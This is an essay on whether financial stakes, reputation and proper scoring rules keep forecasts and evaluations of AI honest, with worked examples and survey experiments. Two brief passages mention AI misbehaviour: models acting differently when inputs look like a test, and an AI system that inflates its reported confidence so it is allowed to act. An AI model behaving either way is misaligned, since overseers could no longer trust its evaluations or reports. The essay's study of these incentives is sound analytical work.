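# Money, reputation and scored track records as sources of honesty in AI forecasts and evaluations

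## What distorts claims about AI, and what could hold people to the truth?

Most people learn about artificial intelligence from other people's claims about it. Some of these claims are forecasts, such as that AI systems will write nearly all software by some date, or that there is a 5% chance they will cause a catastrophe this century. Others are evaluations of what an existing AI model can do or how safely it behaves, usually given as a score on a set of tasks. Legislators, investors and customers act on both kinds of claim, but few can check them. The people who make the claims often gain if their audience believes something slightly untrue.

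The risk of losing money, the risk of damaging their reputation, or a public score of how their earlier claims turned out might hold people to the truth about AI. Betting, trade and weather forecasting have long used these methods. How much they can help with claims about AI depends on the kind of claim and what has distorted it.

### Distortion and honest error

A distorted claim departs from what its maker believes or has measured. The plainest case is a falsehood, such as a company publishing a test score of 85% after measuring 70%. Philosophers disagree about how to define a lie, but Thomas Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition requires an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes is false or at least does not believe is true. By that standard, an executive who announces a date for human-level AI without having formed a view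 on it is also insincere, because she does not believe the date is right.

Exaggeration stretches a real belief or measurement. Neri Marsili points out in *Lying and Insincerity* that insincerity comes in degrees when a speaker is uncertain, and probabilities are easy to stretch. A forecaster might privately put the chance of some AI disaster at 10% but say 30% on television. If the disaster never happens, she can say she thought it unlikely all along. Risks can also be understated, as when a company's safety team believes a risk is 10% and its press office calls it "negligible".

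A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. A company might run ten safety tests and report only the seven that went well. Carson distinguishes withholding information from lying and deception, and people have decent reasons to withhold some things, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. An omission distorts a report when readers would have drawn a different conclusion from the full information.

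Vagueness is the hardest of the four to hold anyone responsible for, and in the best-known example it was unintentional. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "a serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, had meant about 65%. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. He later proposed a chart that tied each phrase to a number ("probable" meant about 75%, "almost certain" about 93%), but colleagues he nicknamed the poets resisted because they thought the precision was bogus.

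Although nobody on that board set out to mislead, a phrase that fits a 20% chance as well as an 80% chance also suits forecasters who do, because they can claim afterwards to have been right. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert predictions for decades, joking that he can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. In a 2015 class, published as Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, he described prominent pundits who sound daring but specify no conditions, time frame or likelihood.

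An honest error, by contrast, is a claim that matches what its maker believes or measured but is still wrong. AI testing produces plenty of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers can badly misjudge a model if they do not work at drawing out its abilities, which they call elicitation. A model may fail a task under its default settings and pass once somebody rewords the instructions, so a tester can report the failure truthfully and still misjudge the model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, forbids developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models, but allows for honest errors by exempting statements that were reasonable and in good faith (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

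Outsiders often can't tell an honest mistake from a dishonest claim, because they see the claim, and sometimes a fact that contradicts it, but not what the speaker believed. So a penalty for being wrong will fall on some honest people, and a penalty for dishonesty requires evidence of what someone thought or what happened inside their company.

### Who gains from which distortion

A company that sells an AI model gains when customers and investors overestimate how capable it is, and when regulators overestimate how safe it is. Employers can also profit from overstated capability. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* describes firms that threaten to replace workers with AI to pressure them into accepting lower pay, and others that announced they had replaced staff with AI and then quietly hired people again.

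AI companies may also gain from alarm. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the teaching company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives two reasons. Companies that train large models have lobbied for rules that would burden their competitors, and some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to attract investors, on the theory that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a great deal. Similarly, the linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental and labour harms.

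People outside the industry also have reasons to distort claims about AI. Frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, as CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* observes, and commentators have learned to use this. Campaign groups can raise money by alarming people, and critics whose readers already despise the industry can please them by dismissing every advance as hype. Forecasters who depend on attention face the same temptation. Tetlock told Priceonomics that pundits are in the business of entertaining their base, and that accuracy is "a side constraint".

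Most of this is opinion. The writers attribute motives, some more plausibly than others, but do not measure how often those motives override honesty. A motive also does not show that a particular claim is distorted, since a company can have a commercial interest in publicising a real danger. Audiences therefore need some way to test the claims themselves, instead of only guessing at motives.

### What an event settles, and what only a repeat can check

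A well-worded forecast can be tested by whether the event happens. A probability forecast gives the event a number, such as a 30% chance. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for settling the question once the outcome is known.

Forecasts are hard to score unless the question defines its outcome precisely. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, compares the text that defines a question's outcome to a legal contract, because readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on what would count. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" A better one asks what score the country will receive in a named annual report on political freedom in 2050. Similarly, people could dispute the answer to "Will AI be as good as a doctor by 2030?" whatever happened. They could agree on the answer to "Will any AI model score above 90%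 on a named licensing exam before 1 January 2030, according to the body that sets the exam?", though this covers much less than the person asking wanted to know. Even careful questions sometimes fail. Metaculus's administrators mark a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annul it when events overturn one of its assumptions. Nobody receives a score in either case.

Later events can confirm or refute a forecast, but not an evaluation result. If a company reports that its model scored 83% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), somebody has to run the test again to check the figure. That is harder than it sounds, because the tester makes many choices that change the score, including how to phrase the instructions, how much computation the model may spend on reasoning, whether its safeguards are on, and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model solves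 each task in a set three times in ten. If it gets five independent attempts per task, and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both 30% and 83% are accurate, but a report that gives only the higher number without mentioning the five attempts is misleading.

A test can therefore be repeated reliably only if the first run was well recorded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep full logs, along with the model version, the company that served the model, the code and every setting. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, asks developers to publish the instructions they gave the model and to state which languages and types of input they tested. But in early 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated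 Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent methods for reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published test results, found that 202 of 213 results for OpenAI's model GPT-5 lacked at least one of two basic settings. Outside testers had produced most of those results, so companies are not the only ones leaving settings out. On one mathematics benchmark, three organisations' scores for the same model ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether such a gap comes from dishonesty, a mistake or two different but defensible ways of running the test.

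Who ran the test matters too. A self-report is a result published by the model's developer. An independent evaluation comes from a body that the developer neither owns nor directs, though that body may still depend on the developer for access to the model. Even when someone repeats a test and gets the same result, this confirms only the score. Models sometimes behave differently when the input contains signs of a test, so an accurate score may be a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

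Safety claims often combine evaluations with forecasts. A company that calls a new model safe to release is reporting test results, which others could repeat, and predicting that the release will cause no serious harm.

### Money, reputation and scores

A financial stake is money that a person or firm loses if a claim proves wrong. A roofer who guarantees her work for ten years has one, because she pays if the roof leaks. A bet attaches a stake to an opinion in the same way. Members of the online forum LessWrong customarily bet on their disagreements, and they value the preparation as much as the payout, because betting requires them to turn a vague belief into terms that both sides can settle.

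A prediction market lets a crowd do this at once. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) gives the example of a contract on a cut in US interest rates. If it trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance of a cut at about 30%. A buyer at that price gains 70 cents if the cut comes and loses 30 if it does not. If the true chance is 30%, she breaks even on average, because 0.3 × 70 and 0.7 × 30 both equal 21 cents. Anyone who thinks a cut is more likely than that has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to bet against it. The price is only an approximate forecast, since the exchanges charge fees and it reflects only the views of people who chose to trade.

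A reputational stake is the future trust, business or standing that a person or firm would lose if an audience concluded that a claim was wrong or dishonest. A small-town mechanic who bills for repairs she never made saves an afternoon's work but may lose customers for years. That risk discourages cheating only if customers can find out. Tetlock and Peter Scoblic point out in *The Power of Precise Predictions* that a prediction nobody can disprove puts no reputation at risk.

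Track-record scoring means grading many forecasts against their outcomes by a fixed rule and then publishing or using the result. A weather forecaster, for example, gives a percentage chance of rain each day and finds out the next whether it rained. One outcome can't show that such a forecast was wrong, so it takes many days to judge her. In 2012 an online prediction market gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld the law, and a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), answer that the market had left a 25% chance of that result.

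A long series of forecasts can reveal distortion that no single forecast would, because it lets people check calibration, the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. Asterisk (2026) applies this test to markets by asking whether events priced at 70% occur about 70% of the time. The Weather Channel has admitted to inflating small chances of rain, so that 5% might be broadcast as 20%. Nobody could object on any one day, but viewers who kept count over a few hundred such days would notice that it rained on only about one in twenty.

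The most common rule for grading forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The Supreme Court forecast scores (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625. If the court had struck the law down, the forecast would have scored (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

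Averaged over many questions, the Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her average score is 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, does better, with an average of 0.09.

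In practice, money, reputation and scored track records are combined. Metaculus pays cash prizes to the most accurate forecasters in its tournaments, and a published score also affects a forecaster's reputation. Whether any of the three rewards honesty depends on conditions that claims about AI often fail to meet. A forecast about next year's models will resolve soon enough to pay a bettor or grade a forecaster, but a forecast of human extinction may never pay anyone. A self-reported test score can't be checked unless someone gets the access and settings needed to rerun the test. The question is therefore which mechanisms work for which kinds of claim, and whether some claims have no mechanism that works.

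## Why should a bet, a score or a reputation make honesty pay?

The payoff from a bet is the easiest of the three to calculate. A trader who pays c dollars for a $1 prediction-market contract, and believes the chance of the event is p, expects to earn p − c dollars. When the interest-rate contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the chance of a cut is 35% expects to make 5 cents by buying it, and one who thinks it is 95% expects to make 65 cents. A trader who thinks it is 20% would expect to lose 10 cents.

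So a trader who buys just to look confident should expect to lose money. But a purchase shows only that the trader thinks the probability is above 30%. The size of the bet is a poor guide to how far above, because it also depends on how much money she has and how much she minds losing it.

People who want to know a forecaster's exact probability can offer her a series of bets. Suppose they offer one contract at every price from 1 cent to 99 cents, each paying $1 if the event happens, and she names a cut-off and buys every contract up to that price. If she believes the event has a 30% chance, her best cut-off is 30 cents. If she names 60, she also buys the thirty contracts priced from 31 to 60 cents, each worth only 30 cents to her, and loses $4.65 on them on average. If she names 10, she passes up contracts on which she expected to make $1.90. In general, her best cut-off is her true probability,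 and the further her cut-off is from it, the faster the cost grows.

### Why the Brier score favours the true number

The Brier score has the same structure as the ladder. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and she scores q². Her average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

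She cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (q − p)², is zero if she reports her true belief and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting honestly. With a belief of 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if she reports 30% and 0.21 + 0.3² = 0.30 if she reports 60%.

Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. There are infinitely many proper rules, but some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster's average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%. She would do best to round every forecast to 0% or 100%.

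The proof assumes that she cares only about her average score, but she may also dislike risk when money depends on it. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an investor who pays an analyst 100, minus 100 times her Brier score, for a forecast of whether a project will succeed. If she believes the chance is 75% and says so, she receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If she says 50%, she receives 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst takes the certain 75, and the investor wrongly concludes that she thinks success and failure are equally likely. When the investor doesn't know how much risk an analyst will tolerate, a fixed payment rule like this generally lets the investor learn only which outcome she thinks is more likely.

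Organisers can stop caution from pulling forecasts towards 50% by rewarding forecasters with chances of winning a single prize. The forecaster reports a probability q, and the organisers draw a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below q, she wins the prize if the event happens. If r is above q, she wins it with probability r. If she believes the event has probability p, her overall chance of winning is qp + (1 − q²)/2, which is highest when q = p. Because she can only win or not win, she has no safer option to choose.

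A proper rule may also pay too little for the work behind a careful forecast, which can take weeks when the subject is AI. Suppose Liu and Saona's analyst starts at 50% and could do research that would move her to either 25% or 75%. The research raises her average payment from 75 to 81.25. If she values the time and effort at more than 6.25, she skips the research and honestly reports 50%.

A forecaster might believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is between 1% and 20%, and have no view on where in that range it lies. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that, if the people asking tell her nothing more, no scoring rule can make her honest range her one best answer. The only rules that don't penalise her for reporting it give her the same score whatever she says.

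### When the forecaster gains from something besides the score

Consider a commentator who privately puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% and earns more by sounding alarmed. Let g be her outside gain per unit of exaggeration, and K the money she loses per point of Brier score. If she exaggerates by d, she gains gd and pays an extra Kd² on average. Her profit, gd − Kd², is highest when

d = g/(2K).

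Say each added percentage point brings her $10 in speaking fees, so that g is $1,000, and K is $2,500. Her best exaggeration is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2, so she announces 30%. The extra 20 points earn her $200 in fees and cost her $100 in penalties. If K were ten times as large, she would announce 12%. No finite penalty brings her back to exactly 10%, because a small enough exaggeration always earns her more in fees than it costs her in penalties.

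Choosing a different rule does not help much. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a forecaster with such a gain will shade her report under any smooth proper rule. For small gains, she shades it by the slope of the gain divided by the curvature of the score, meaning how sharply the penalty steepens. Under the Brier score this amount is the same whatever she believes, so readers who knew g and K could subtract it. They seldom know either, but they could compare her forecasts with what happened. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows in proportion to one over its square. A tenfold increase in K would shrink the commentator's exaggeration from 20 points to 2, but detecting it would then take a hundred times as many outcomes.

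The gain from misreporting is often all-or-nothing, because someone approves or refuses something based on the report. Lovén and Tarkoma's main case is an AI system that reports its confidence that an action will succeed and is allowed to act if that number is high enough. They suggest that a regulator judging a company's own risk assessment faces a similar situation. In their worked example, the regulator wants to approve anything with a true chance of success of at least 40%, and approval is worth as much to the applicant as 0.09 points of Brier score. Applicants will therefore exaggerate by up to 0.3, since exaggerating by that much worsens their expected Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09.

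If the regulator sets the bar at 40%, every applicant with a true chance of 10% or more finds it worthwhile to report at least 40% and pass. If it sets the bar at 70%, only applicants with a true chance of 40% or more find it worthwhile to reach the bar, so the regulator approves exactly the right ones despite the inflated reports. However, every applicant between 40% and 70% reports 70%, which misleads anyone else who reads the number. The regulator also needs to know what approval is worth to the applicant. If it is worth more than 0.36 points, the score lost by reporting 100% instead of 40%, no bar separates applicants above 40% from those below. Approval could easily be worth more than that to a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release.

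An alternative is to pay the expert enough to make her indifferent to the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a civic ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. If the mayor knows what the indoor booking is worth to the forecaster, he can add a payment that offsets it, so that she again does best by reporting honestly. If he knows it only roughly, she still has some reason to misreport, but Boutilier proves a limit on how far her report will be from her true belief, and the limit shrinks as the mayor's estimate improves. He advises decision makers to consult experts whose interests match their own or are small. The payment might be modest for a rain forecast, but offsetting an AI company's interest in its own release might require paying it roughly what the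 release is worth.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by influencing the events they forecast. For example, people who hear a forecast of high inflation may rush to buy goods, which pushes prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the true probability drift part of the way towards the forecast. If it drifts a fifth of the way, a forecaster who initially believes the probability is 70% gets her best average Brier score by saying about 77%, because the higher forecast makes the event more likely and so easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster maximises her score by steering the person she advises towards the worse of two actions.

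### Prizes for the best forecaster

Organisers rarely pay forecasters in proportion to their scores. They usually rank them and reward the ones at the top, which costs less to run and attracts more publicity but also changes the forecasters' incentives.

Suppose ten people forecast the same event, and the best score wins a prize. Nine say 70%, and the last also believes 70%. If she says 70%, all ten tie and she gets a tenth of the prize. If she says 100%, she wins the whole prize if the event happens, so her expected share is seven tenths. Even saying 0%, which she thinks is badly wrong, would give her an expected share of three tenths. Switching from 70% to 100% worsens her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 but multiplies her expected winnings by seven.

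In a contest with many questions, somebody who always says 0% or 100% will usually lose, but forecasters still have a milder incentive to exaggerate. The winner of a large contest tends to be both skilled and lucky, and bolder forecasts raise the chance of being very lucky. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results. He had built one model of the games and another of what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

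Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, find that forecasters who want to beat a rival typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. They also show how a decision maker who expects this can adjust the reported numbers. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) show in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* that a winner-take-all prize spreads forecasts too far apart when forecasters all respond to one another. The damage to a crowd's combined forecast may be smaller. Witkowski and colleagues cite a result that, under a common model of what forecasters know, the simple average of such strategic forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. They add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging and can use honest reports.

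They also prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery instead. Each entrant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with the difference between her score and the average of everyone else's. In the ten-person contest, the tenth forecaster would have a 10% chance if she honestly said 70% and a 9.1% chance if she said 100%. Honesty improves her chance only slightly, and on a single question the prize will often go to a mediocre forecaster. With many unrelated questions, the organisers can hold one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%.

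Organisers can't easily avoid comparing forecasters with one another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), nobody seems to want to reward absolute accuracy alone, because people could then earn excellent scores by forecasting every day that the sun will rise.

### Reputation for skill

Most people who make public claims about AI never enter a contest or receive a score, but they do have an audience that forms an opinion of them. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an expert who wants to look accurate usually will not say what she really thinks.

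Economists call statements that cost nothing to make "cheap talk". In the model, an expert privately receives evidence about a future event, and the more skilled she is, the more reliable her evidence. She makes a statement. Later the audience sees what happened, compares it with her statement, and revises its opinion of her skill. She cares only about that opinion, not about what the audience does with her advice, so her only reason to distort her statement is to look good.

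Suppose everyone thinks an AI company has a 90% chance of releasing its next model by December. An analyst's private sources, who are right 70% of the time, tell her to expect a delay. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a release is now (0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%. She will probably look wrong if she predicts a delay, so she predicts a release, and the audience never hears the evidence that should have lowered its estimate to 79%.

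Announcing 79% wouldn't help her. If her sources had told her to expect a release, she would have said 95%, so an audience that knows how good her sources are can tell from "79%" which way they pointed. If the release happens, as is likely, she will look less skilled than if she had said 95%. In this version of the model she is honest only if the public's starting estimate lies between 30% and 70%, because then her evidence is strong enough to decide which outcome looks likelier. Outside that range, she would say the same thing whatever she had heard, so a sensible audience learns nothing from her.

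Ottaviani and Sørensen then let the evidence vary by degrees, and find that the expert almost never reports it honestly. The direction of the distortion depends on what she knows about her own skill. If she does not know how skilled she is, she herds, shading her report towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme forecast looks too much like the result of bad evidence.

If she knows her own skill, and the audience takes her statement as her honest overall opinion, she exaggerates instead. Suppose the consensus is that AI will reach some milestone in 2035, and two experts both find evidence pointing to 2029. The weaker expert gives her evidence the same weight as the consensus, so her honest forecast is 2032. The better one gives hers three times the weight, so her honest forecast is the middle of 2030. Since skilled people move further from the consensus, distance from it looks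 like a sign of skill, and the weaker expert is tempted to say 2030 as well. If the audience instead takes the statement as a report of raw evidence, an expert who knows her own skill still leans towards the consensus, but less so the more skilled she is.

An audience that understands this is not fooled on average, but it loses information. In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the expert can credibly convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. For example, the audience may believe her if she says "earlier than most people think" but not if she says "2029". Because experts' statements are so coarse, audiences are slow to learn which experts are good. An audience that takes experts' statements at face value comes away with the wrong date.

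One exception is when the public has no prior expectation. There is then no consensus to lean towards, and the expert's best choice is to report what her evidence shows. Forecasts would therefore be most likely to be honest on new questions, before a conventional answer has formed. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested part of this in a laboratory, where evaluators checked reports against outcomes. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected them to tell the truth.

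The model leaves out reputation for honesty, which is separate from reputation for skill. Customers who catch a mechanic cheating stop trusting her, but they don't conclude that she is unskilled. AI forecasters with nothing to sell may worry mostly about looking skilled, while a company that publishes test results on its own models also has to worry about looking dishonest.

### The chance of exposure and the size of the loss

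A person or firm generally has an incentive not to distort a claim when the chance of exposure, multiplied by the loss that would follow, exceeds the gain. If a company would gain $20 million by overstating how safe its model is, and there is a 10% chance of exposure, the threatened loss has to exceed $200 million to deter it. At a 1% chance, it has to exceed $2 billion. The loss can be of any kind, including a fine, a lawsuit, a lost bet or customers who leave.

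When the audience punishes every claim that turns out wrong, honest people are sometimes punished too, so deterring dishonesty takes a larger penalty. Suppose honest safety claims prove wrong 10% of the time and distorted ones 30% of the time. Distortion adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of a penalty, so deterring a company that would gain $20 million from it takes a penalty of more than $100 million. An honest company facing that penalty expects to lose more than $10 million by making a claim. It may say nothing, or say something too vague to be wrong.

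An audit avoids part of this problem because it looks for evidence of what the claimant knew. In Chan's model, investigators can discover that an expert misreported, for instance by subpoenaing documents, and larger lies are more likely to be discovered. The larger the penalty for failing an audit, the closer to the truth an expert does best to report. If she receives a flat fee instead of a score and has nothing else to gain, she does best to report the exact truth. Chan concedes that investigators may not be able to tell whether an expert misreported, because an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one.

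Incentives also depend on whether the penalty grows with the size of the lie. If small distortions are hard to detect and carry small penalties, people who gain from them will nearly always distort a little, as the commentator did under the Brier score. If every distortion has the same chance of exposure and the same penalty, trivial distortions are not worth the risk, but anyone who does decide to lie may as well tell the lie that benefits them most.

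Even a large penalty will not deter dishonesty if exposure is unlikely enough, or if someone other than the person who gained bears the penalty. An executive who overstates a model's safety this year may collect a bonus and leave before anyone reruns the tests. Reputation does not guarantee honesty either when leniency keeps bringing in money, as it did for credit rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of the bonds they rated. Bets and scores also cannot reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings or publish the score.

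## Do people report their beliefs more honestly when money or their name is at stake?

The best-known argument for betting on one's opinions comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote in 2012 that "a bet is a tax on bullshit." In *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he explains that a bet costs insincere speakers more than sincere ones, because people who bet on claims they privately doubt should expect to lose money. Willingness to bet is therefore a sign of honest belief. In another post, *Bets and Beliefs*, he adds that betting also reduces empty talk, because people who may have to bet think more carefully before they speak.

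In an excerpt in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, the economist Noah Smith argues that a bet need not reveal a belief, because its risk depends on what else the bettor owns. An investor with most of her savings in AI companies might bet that AI progress will stall even though she thinks it won't, because the bet would pay out when her shares fell. Tabarrok answers that most bets are too specific to serve as insurance. For example, he once bet a friend on how an expert would answer a question, and the outcome was unrelated to any share price.

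A second objection is that people who feel obliged to bet may stop sharing half-formed ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks scholars should be ashamed if they won't bet publicly on their views, and his colleague Tyler Cowen fears this would become "a tax upon ideas". In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It), Caplan partly agrees, but says the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners correct them.

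Whether money or reputation makes people report their beliefs more honestly is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because researchers can't observe what people privately believe. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about American politics that ask the same factual questions with and without a reward for correct answers. If the answers change, some of the unpaid ones were not people's best judgement. These surveys did not ask about AI, but respondents faced the familiar temptation to give the answer that suited their own side.

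### Paying for correct answers

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes a 1988 survey that asked about unemployment, which had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under President Reagan, a Republican. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Many political scientists took such gaps to mean that the two parties' supporters perceive different realities. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, suspected that many respondents were showing support for their party rather than reporting what they believed.

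In October 2008, a national online sample answered ten politically loaded factual questions, with 20 seconds for each. For every correct answer, a randomly chosen half earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which made each correct answer worth about 17 cents. The researchers placed all answers on a scale from the most Republican-friendly to the most Democrat-friendly. On the eight questions with a clear party gap, unpaid Democrats and Republicans were 11.8% of the scale apart, while paid ones were 5.3% apart, or 55% less.

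Bullock and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. A Democrat thinks there is a probability p that the answer flattering her party is correct. Being right is worth 1 to her for honesty's sake, plus a payment I, and cheering is worth c. The flattering answer is worth (1 + I)p + c to her on average, and the other answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p), so she cheers when

c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

If she gives the flattering answer a 20% chance of being right, she cheers without payment whenever c is above 0.6. If the payment is worth as much to her as honesty (I = 1), she cheers only when c is above 1.2. But if she has no idea which answer is right, p is 0.5 and the threshold is zero at any payment, because choosing the other answer wouldn't improve her chance of being paid.

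The researchers ran another experiment in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid between 10 cents and $1 for a correct answer, and offered some people a fifth to a third of that amount for answering "don't know". Among respondents on a flat fee, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by 14.5% of the scale. Paying for correct answers cut this gap by 60%, to 5.8%, and paying for "don't know" as well cut it by about 80%, to 2.8%. Nearly half the answers in the group paid for both were "don't know". On how much unemployment had changed under George W. Bush, for example, the parties were about 0.9 percentage points apart on a flat fee, 0.4 when paid for correct answers and 0.2 when also paid for "don't know".

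The 80% figure probably overstates how much of the gap was insincere. The researchers gave every "don't know" the same neutral position on the scale for both parties, so the gap would have vanished if everyone had answered "don't know". Malka and Adelman point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that some people who gave this answer might otherwise have offered a sincere best guess, based on what they knew about the parties. Paying them to say "don't know" would then have removed honest guesses along with insincere answers.

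Prior and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2004 and 2008 on nationally representative samples, with $1 or $2 for each correct answer about the economy. They measured bias as the share of errors that made the respondent's party look good minus the share that made it look bad. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The most politically knowledgeable partisans gave the most biased answers, but only when nothing encouraged accuracy.

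In 2008, Prior and colleagues also told one group on screen, in red letters, that accurate answers were really important to the research. This free appeal reduced bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as the $2 payments, which reduced it to 3.8. However, a similar appeal by Bullock and colleagues had no significant effect. Prior and colleagues also found that neither money nor the appeal had a reliable effect when the questions mentioned President Bush by name.

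Economic forecasts are more like AI forecasts than quiz answers about the past are. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked roughly 1,000 Americans in September 2024, two months before the presidential election, to predict inflation over the following year. In March 2025, after Donald Trump took office, they asked a similar number, about half of whom had also been in the first group. Some respondents were promised a fixed $4 a year later, and the others up to $10 depending on how close their forecast came.

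Among people on the fixed fee, Democrats' average inflation forecast rose from 1.7% before the election to 11.6% after it, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%, meaning they expected prices to drop. Paying for accuracy shrank the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%, and their averages no longer differed significantly. Democrats and Republicans paid for accuracy also reacted alike when shown the central bank's projections, while those on the fixed fee reacted differently from each other. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the partisan disagreement in ordinary inflation surveys is cheap talk.

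Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, found instead that paying people for correct predictions did little or nothing to narrow the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' economic forecasts. Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that in April and May 2025 Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published. Unpaid Republicans were more optimistic than unpaid Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. Among people offered a $2 bonus for a correct prediction, the gap was 0.38, and the drop was small enough to be chance. Those offered the bonus did spend longer on the questions and look up more information.

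The conflict between the two experiments could come from how they paid people. Rholes and Wabitsch paid people more the closer they came, so even someone with only a rough idea of inflation had a reason to move her answer towards her best guess. Graham paid for the correct number, which many people may have thought they had little chance of getting. The two experiments also used different statistics to compare the parties.

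Across 44 American studies, including most of those above, the effects are smaller than the early studies suggested. Methods meant to get more sincere answers shrank the party gap by about a quarter on average, and payment for correct answers shrank it by about a third. Larger payments have not reliably worked better than small ones. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, a 10-cent reward cut the gap by 56% and a $1 reward cut it by 80%, but there is only weak evidence that the difference was real.

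### Beliefs, or guesses at the expected answer

Malka and Adelman doubt that money reveals what people believe. Someone who doubts that humans are warming the planet may know which answer a university researcher will mark as correct. If he gives that answer for a dollar, the gap between the parties' answers shrinks, but he has shown only that he can predict the researcher's view, not what he believes himself. Bullock and the political scientist Gabriel Lenz reply that this is unlikely to explain the results when a survey has as many questions favouring Republicans as favouring Democrats.

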